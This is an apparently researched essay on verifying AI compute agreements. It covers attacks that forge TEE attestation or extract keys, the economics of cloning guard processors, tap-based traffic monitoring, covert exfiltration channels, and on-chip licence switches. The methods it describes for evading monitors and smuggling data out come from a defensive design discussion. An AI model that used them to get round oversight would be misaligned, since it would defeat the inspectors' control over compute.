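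The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software, then changes the processor's record of that software. The processor signs the altered record, and the machine passes attestation as if it were running approved software. This works even with TDX's stronger memory protection on. Under the default setting, the attacker can also read other customers' data. SGX and SEV-SNP are also vulnerable to lost writes, but the forged attestation was on TDX.

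DDRop was the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). It also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice.

A guard with this weakness would keep its own key and identity, so looking for duplicates would not expose it, but an inspector who opened the machine could find the added board. After extracting a key, the attacker can remove the equipment and leave nothing behind.

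### The secret seed in AMD's processors

In AMD's server chips, a small security processor on the same silicon produces the attestation keys. It resembles a guard processor more closely than Intel's large processors do. It derives the keys from a secret 256-bit seed, and AMD designed the calculation so that a key stolen from old firmware could not be used to impersonate new firmware.

Suppose there are only four firmware versions, numbered 0 to 3, and *h* is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. From the seed *S*, the chip computes *K*3 = *h*(*S*), *K*2 = *h*(*K*3), *K*1 = *h*(*K*2) and *K*0 = *h*(*K*1). A chip with version 1 gives its firmware *K*1. An attacker who breaks that firmware can also compute *K*0, but not *K*2 or *K*3. The real scheme has 256 possible version numbers for each of three layers of firmware.

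Anyone who has the permanent secret *S* can compute every key. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract *S* from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge attestation statements for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet written. A firmware-derived guard key would fail in the same way if its permanent secret leaked.

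Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first part a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second part needed no action because it depended on the first. A server's owner can still reinstall the vulnerable firmware, extract the seed, and then claim to be running the latest version, though AMD's response may reassure customers who worry about outsiders. Shen and Qin propose changing the chip's circuits or its permanent boot code, neither of which AMD can change in processors it has already sold.

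Researchers had already extracted AMD's attestation secrets in 2019, from processors whose key never changed, and in 2021, by disturbing the power supply of several generations of chips. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how someone in control of an AMD server can forge valid attestation reports with software alone, without extracting a key.

### The vendors' answer

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice on the attack, that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies had also said that Battering RAM, an attack on DDR4 servers that SecurityWeek reported a few weeks earlier, was out of scope.

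Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies never promised complete protection against someone with physical access to the machine, but object that many services use the processors to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They name data-center insiders, supply-chain tampering and government orders as ways to get physical access.

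Intel and AMD's position is reasonable for servers in a guarded building whose operator doesn't want to attack its own customers. But a guard processor restrains the operator, so the main attack its designers have to prevent is one that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

### What changed after the attacks

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update, a type of processor patch, could fix the memory encryption. When Intel repairs a software flaw, services can refuse processors that lack the update. Here there was no update to require, so services that checked only Intel's rating could not exclude vulnerable machines.

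An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write. But it was slower and supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while servers needed up to a terabyte. Intel has discontinued that version.

Intel's notice does not mention revoking any keys. Intel could revoke the certificate of a processor whose key had leaked, but an attacker could extract a key from another processor. A service would also find it hard to notice a clone, because one server may run many protected virtual machines, so many statements from one processor are normal. A guard that serves a single accelerator should appear only once, which makes a duplicate more suspicious.

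Services responded mainly by limiting who could join. Every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added some, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Some now keep a list of approved processors or check that a server is in a known data center. In a project called Proof of Cloud, people confirm in person that a particular company controls a particular processor, though checking every processor this way would be slow.

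Intel has also published a design for "platform ownership endorsement", in which a data center's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor changes its identifier, which invalidates older endorsements. Intel had not released the necessary tools when the essay appeared. *TEE Anchor* also proposes that an organization vouch for the machines.

These measures depend on trusting whoever runs the building. For guard processors, inspectors would have to sign instead of the owner, and their signature could be trusted only as long as they were sure that nobody had opened the machine since their visit.

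The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. This is weak reassurance, because a successful attacker would leave little evidence.

### A small guard in its owner's hands

A guard that keeps all its data on its own chip would avoid WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, because there would be no external memory traffic to watch or interrupt. A guard that only supplies session keys needs little memory, so this design suits it. A guard that inspects training data or stores copies of a model might need external memory, as some programmable network cards do. Its designers could then use encryption that changes with every write and detects old data. The older SGX suggests this is practical for a few hundred megabytes.

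Keeping everything on one chip would not solve the problems with AMD's security processor. Shen and Qin exploited mistakes in its boot code and in the circuits around its seed, and the 2021 attack disturbed its power supply. A guard's designers could make similar mistakes. Simpler firmware would give them fewer chances to do so, and they could have experts test the design before the factory made the chip.

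The owner also has far more time than a technician who needs 15 minutes alone with a server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the longer chips are in use, the longer adversaries have to look for ways around their security. An owner could practise on spare guards for years, destroying as many as necessary, before touching one that an inspector might examine.

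However, the researchers did not have to defeat an enclosure that erases keys when opened. Their results therefore show how quickly an attacker can succeed after reaching the electronics, but not how hard it would be to reach them.

### How well AI chips protect their own keys

The same question applies to the accelerator's identity key, which would be used to prove the chip's identity to a guard or an inspector. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security issue for checking a chip's location remotely. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

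There is little public evidence on how hard it is to extract keys from NVIDIA's chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) is based on scattered documents and experiments, with some speculation where information was missing. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing system to resist advanced physical attacks. They think an adversary might be able to extract keys with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire a chip, or a laser scanning microscope. Their evidence comes from research on other hardware, not from an extraction on an NVIDIA GPU. So the difficulty is unknown, and it would be unwise to assume that it is high.

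Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Someone who copied a GPU's key would not copy these differences. Their program makes parts of the chip race one another and records the order in which they finish. In tests on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs was right every time.

The method is at an early stage, and each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres, given the speed of signals in optical fibre. Tee and Happel also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip's answers. An accelerator that checked its guard this way would need a secret store of answers recorded at the factory, and could use each answer only once.

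### What one extraction buys

Suppose an owner has 10,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. The owner needs one device key if the accelerators accept any certified guard, and 10,000 keys if each accelerator is paired with its own guard.

The equipment adds little to the cost per accelerator in either case, because the owner can reuse it. Even the old estimate of $170,000 would add only $17 per accelerator. Pairing multiplies the costs that recur with each guard, such as labor. At TEE.fail's 15 minutes a key and $100 an hour for a technician, labor comes to $25 a guard. The table leaves out the equipment and compares this figure with more expensive extractions.

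| Recurring cost of one extraction | Any certified guard accepted | Each accelerator paired | Paired cost as a share of the accelerators' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | $250,000 | 0.08% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 million | 3.3% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million | 33% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 billion | 333% |

Without pairing, even a $100,000 extraction costs the owner only $10 per accelerator. Better protection for the key would hardly deter the owner unless it made extraction practically impossible or the makers quickly noticed and revoked the clones. With pairing, extraction at that price would cost more than three times as much as the accelerators. But if guards were as easy to open as the servers in these experiments, the owner could defeat the guards on the whole cluster with 2,500 hours of work, a little over one person-year.

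The risk of damage has a similar effect. If each attempt had a 50% chance of triggering the enclosure and destroying the accelerator, an owner who needed only one key would lose on average one accelerator, worth $30,000, before succeeding. Extracting a key for every accelerator would destroy about 5,000 of them, worth $150 million, and the owner would have to account for them to inspectors.

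## Designs that do not depend on one guard's identity

Most defences against false guards try to stop an owner from copying or forging credentials, or limit what one stolen key can open. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system in which a stolen key would matter less. No device in it gives an accelerator permission to run. Instead, network taps record what enters and leaves a group of accelerators, and inspectors from a rival state later check random parts of the record. Signing keys, seals and physically unclonable functions can still help, but the system does not rely on them alone to defend against counterfeits.

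### Recording traffic instead of approving it

A tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. In outline, the system handles a request like this:

1. A request, such as a question for a chatbot, reaches the accelerators over a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. A tap on the cable hashes the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes.
3. The owner stores the traffic and keeps notes on what each part of it was.
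4. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. Those computers hash the traffic again, repeat the AI computation to see if it gives the recorded answer, and check whether it followed the rules.
6. The inspectors receive the verdict but never see the traffic.

The owner can't rewrite the record later, because finding different data with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

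Cheating with a false tap is harder than cheating with a false guard that only has to supply session keys. If the tap sends nothing, the inspectors notice the missing hashes. If it sends random numbers, the owner has no traffic that matches them and fails the first challenge. The tap has to send hashes of a plausible, innocent record, and because the inspectors will repeat some of the computations in that record, someone must actually have run them.

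An owner might do legitimate work on some accelerators and use the rest for a secret project. Cankaya would therefore compare the recorded work with what the hardware should have produced at capacity, which limits how much capacity the owner can hide. This accounting is still under development.

The taps are also useless if data can go around them. Inspectors would have to continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices those people touch, the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. They would also open a random sample of devices to check who made them. Cankaya considers these measures unavoidable because, in the near future, nobody is likely to make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a capable state. The design therefore relies on people and cameras around the device for much of the assurance that other designs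 get from a secret key.

### Three computers from three suppliers

Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into building a processor that two rival states could both trust. Instead, each state would bring a computer it trusts. The isolated area would contain at least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Their hardware, software and supply chains would all differ. They would all receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the area unless they agreed. The taps would also contain several small processors from different suppliers, which would compute the same hashes and compare them.

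Suppose a recorded workload broke the rules, and the owner has rigged their own computer to approve everything. The other two computers report a violation, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. To get all three to approve the workload, the owner would have to corrupt the other two as well. If the owner had a 10% chance of secretly corrupting each one, and the two attempts were independent, the chance of corrupting both would be 1%. But if both computers shared a flawed component, the chance could be close to 10%. Cankaya therefore wants the computers to share as little code and hardware as possible.

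Repeating AI computations takes powerful accelerators, which neither side can fully verify. Cankaya proposes having an untrusted accelerator do the calculation without seeing the owner's claimed answer. A small, trusted device would hold that answer and compare it with the accelerator's result. A rigged accelerator could not copy the claimed answer, so it would have to compute the right one.

The inspectors also don't need a certificate to recognize a computer that they built, brought to the site and have watched ever since. They would need a certificate if they lost sight of it.

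### Watching the other side's devices

An owner won't let the inspectors' devices handle confidential data without a way to check what those devices send out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the edge of the data center that makes this check possible. The gateway relies on passive optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that send part of the light down each of two paths. A splitter contains no processor, so either side can inspect it under a microscope.

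The inspectors rely on one processor in the gateway to hash the traffic. A splitter on its output gives the owner a copy of everything it sends. The owner can compute the same hashes from the original traffic, and so would notice any additional data. The hashes then pass through a device that the owner controls, which evens out their timing so that the processor can't signal by sending some early or late. A second splitter shows the inspectors whether the owner's device changed any hashes. Cankaya calls this arrangement "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

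Neither side has to authenticate the other's processor, because a hash has one correct value that anyone with the data can compute.

This protects the owner better than the inspectors, though. The owner can check every hash, but the inspectors never see the traffic, so they can't immediately tell if the owner has replaced the inspectors' processor with a fake that hashes invented data. They would have to detect a swap through physical monitoring or later challenges.

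The gateway also overwrites parts of each message's header, such as port numbers, where the owner could hide information. The replacement values have to be random, and anyone who chose them alone could hide information in them, so the owner and the inspectors generate them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the owner chose 1011 and the inspectors chose 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot control the result.

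For a data center with 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the owner would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in hardware.

An owner might be able to get results out without a false tap. Repeating an AI computation can give slightly different answers because of rounding, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Recording enough detail to repeat each computation exactly would prevent most of this leakage. *Verifying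 AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar design that measures how well a permitted computation predicts the output, since the output can hide less data when the prediction is accurate.

### Checking how a chip was made

A state that trusts only its own devices still has to get chips for them. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a University of Oxford survey, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and found no single technique sufficient. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also suggest that neutral organizations do the checking, because chip makers keep so much of their work secret. Guard processors would warrant the strictest checks, since one small chip may control much more valuable hardware.

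The attacks in the survey include malicious circuits hidden in designs that a chip maker buys from other companies. An attacker could also replace the silicon inside a chip's package, which would produce a false guard that looks genuine from the outside. An update cannot fix either problem once the chip is in use.

Inspectors can check a chip by stripping off its layers and scanning each one with an electron microscope. Because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by stripping many copies to different depths at once. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can only do it to a sample, and it may miss some changes. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

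A microscope also can't show who else has a copy of the chip's secret key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies two key-management problems that arise when one side distrusts the chip's designer or manufacturer. The first is generating the keys securely. Even if each guard creates its own key, a dishonest designer could rig the random number generator to make the key predictable, then clone guards without opening one.

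The second problem is that designers can normally sign firmware updates, so a hostile designer could turn genuine guards into false ones. The report concludes that the other side needs a secure way to revoke the designer's key. Somebody else would then have to sign updates, and the guards would have to be set up in advance to accept that party's signature.

The designer would normally also supply the reference measurements for attestation. If the inspectors don't trust those measurements, the two sides could start approved firmware together and record new ones. But malicious firmware could report false measurements of itself, so inspectors might also have to scan the part of the chip that stores the first code to run.

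### How many guards to inspect

Physical inspection can reveal a false guard even if its keys and certificates are perfect. If a share *f* of the guards is false and inspectors choose *k* at random, the chance that they find at least one false guard is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of the guards are false, 300 inspections give about a 95% chance of finding one. The total number of guards hardly matters, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million guards as for 10,000.

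The formula holds only if inspectors recognize every false guard they examine. If they recognize only a share *d*, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*. The table shows the effect when 1% of the guards are false.

| False guards that inspectors recognize | Chance of finding one in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in ten | 26% | 2,995 |
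| None | 0% | No number is enough |

If inspectors only had guards sign a random number, the inspection would be in the last row for clones and counterfeits. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware and know what a genuine guard looks like inside.

An owner with a million accelerators, each with its own guard, could free 10,000 of them by replacing just 1% of the guards. If the owner replaced only 1,000 guards, or 0.1%, inspecting a random sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of finding at least one false guard, assuming the inspections always recognize them. With a new random sample every month, the chance would rise to 59% over a three-month training run and 97% over a year if the false guards stayed in place. The owner would therefore want to remove them quickly, which is difficult if someone is watching the building.

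Whether such odds deter an owner depends on the penalty. Cankaya adopts a rule from research on attackers who need to stay hidden. Under this rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain, but at 26% it has to be almost four times as large.

The owner must not be able to predict which guards the inspectors will choose. The inspectors shouldn't have a free choice either, since they might use it to get near equipment they want to spy on. A random number generated jointly by both sides, like the one in the gateway, could select the guards instead.

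Honest owners will also fail some inspections. If one genuine guard in 1,000 has a damaged seal or an unexplained fault, 300 inspections of an honest data center have a 26% chance of finding at least one. An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every such fault as cheating, but dismissing them all would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to find the cause, but does not specify the steps.

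### Costs of depending on inspectors

A state worried about espionage may object most to having inspectors and their equipment in its most sensitive buildings for years. Cankaya proposes an inspection team whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. He also aims to keep the equipment's cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, which for a $30,000 accelerator means $3,000 or $300. Taps at the edge of the data center would require relatively few devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a more precise system might need a device for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions.

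Inspectors who check samples afterwards may also find a violation only after the training run has finished and the owner has the model. However, they can recheck old records with better software, so a trick that works today could still expose the owner next year.

A tap also cannot stop an owner who breaks the agreement openly. If a state expels the inspectors and removes the taps, the other side finds out immediately, but the accelerators keep running. Cankaya's threat model assumes that the cheating state wants to stay hidden. A design that protects against open defection has to make the accelerator itself stop running.

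### Licence checks throughout the accelerator

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes thousands of security blocks spread across an accelerator that stop it unless they regularly receive permission. Each block controls an essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has a usage allowance that is zero when the chip is switched on. To top it up, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and an outside authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. Each operation then uses up some of the allowance.

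An owner can't get around this design with a false guard, because the accelerator isn't controlled by a guard. An intermediary could only deliver the licence, which is valid for one random number in one block. The main type of block contains no secret to extract. It needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

However, makers can build the blocks only into new accelerators. The chips also have to send random numbers out of the data center, about 10 kilobytes at a time, or a gigabyte for 100,000 accelerators. Because encrypted data also looks random, the owner might worry that some of these numbers contain stolen secrets.

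The basic licence also limits how much an accelerator can do, but not what it does. Before renewing a licence, the authority would still need evidence about the owner's workloads, which network taps and inspections could provide. Licences might last for days, so an owner who expelled the inspectors could keep using the accelerators only until the current licences expired.

That owner would then want the authority's signing key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences without touching the accelerators. Under the proposal, several parties would share control of the key, and different batches of chips would use different keys. But because the public key is part of the circuit, a batch whose signing key leaked would accept the thief's licences for as long as its chips were in use.

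Mixing several kinds of block on each chip would make one theft less useful. Some blocks could use a different signature method with its own key. Others could each store a unique secret shared with the authority, so extracting one secret would unlock only one block. If the authority did not keep all the keys and secrets in the same place, an attacker would have to steal several keys and a large database of secrets.
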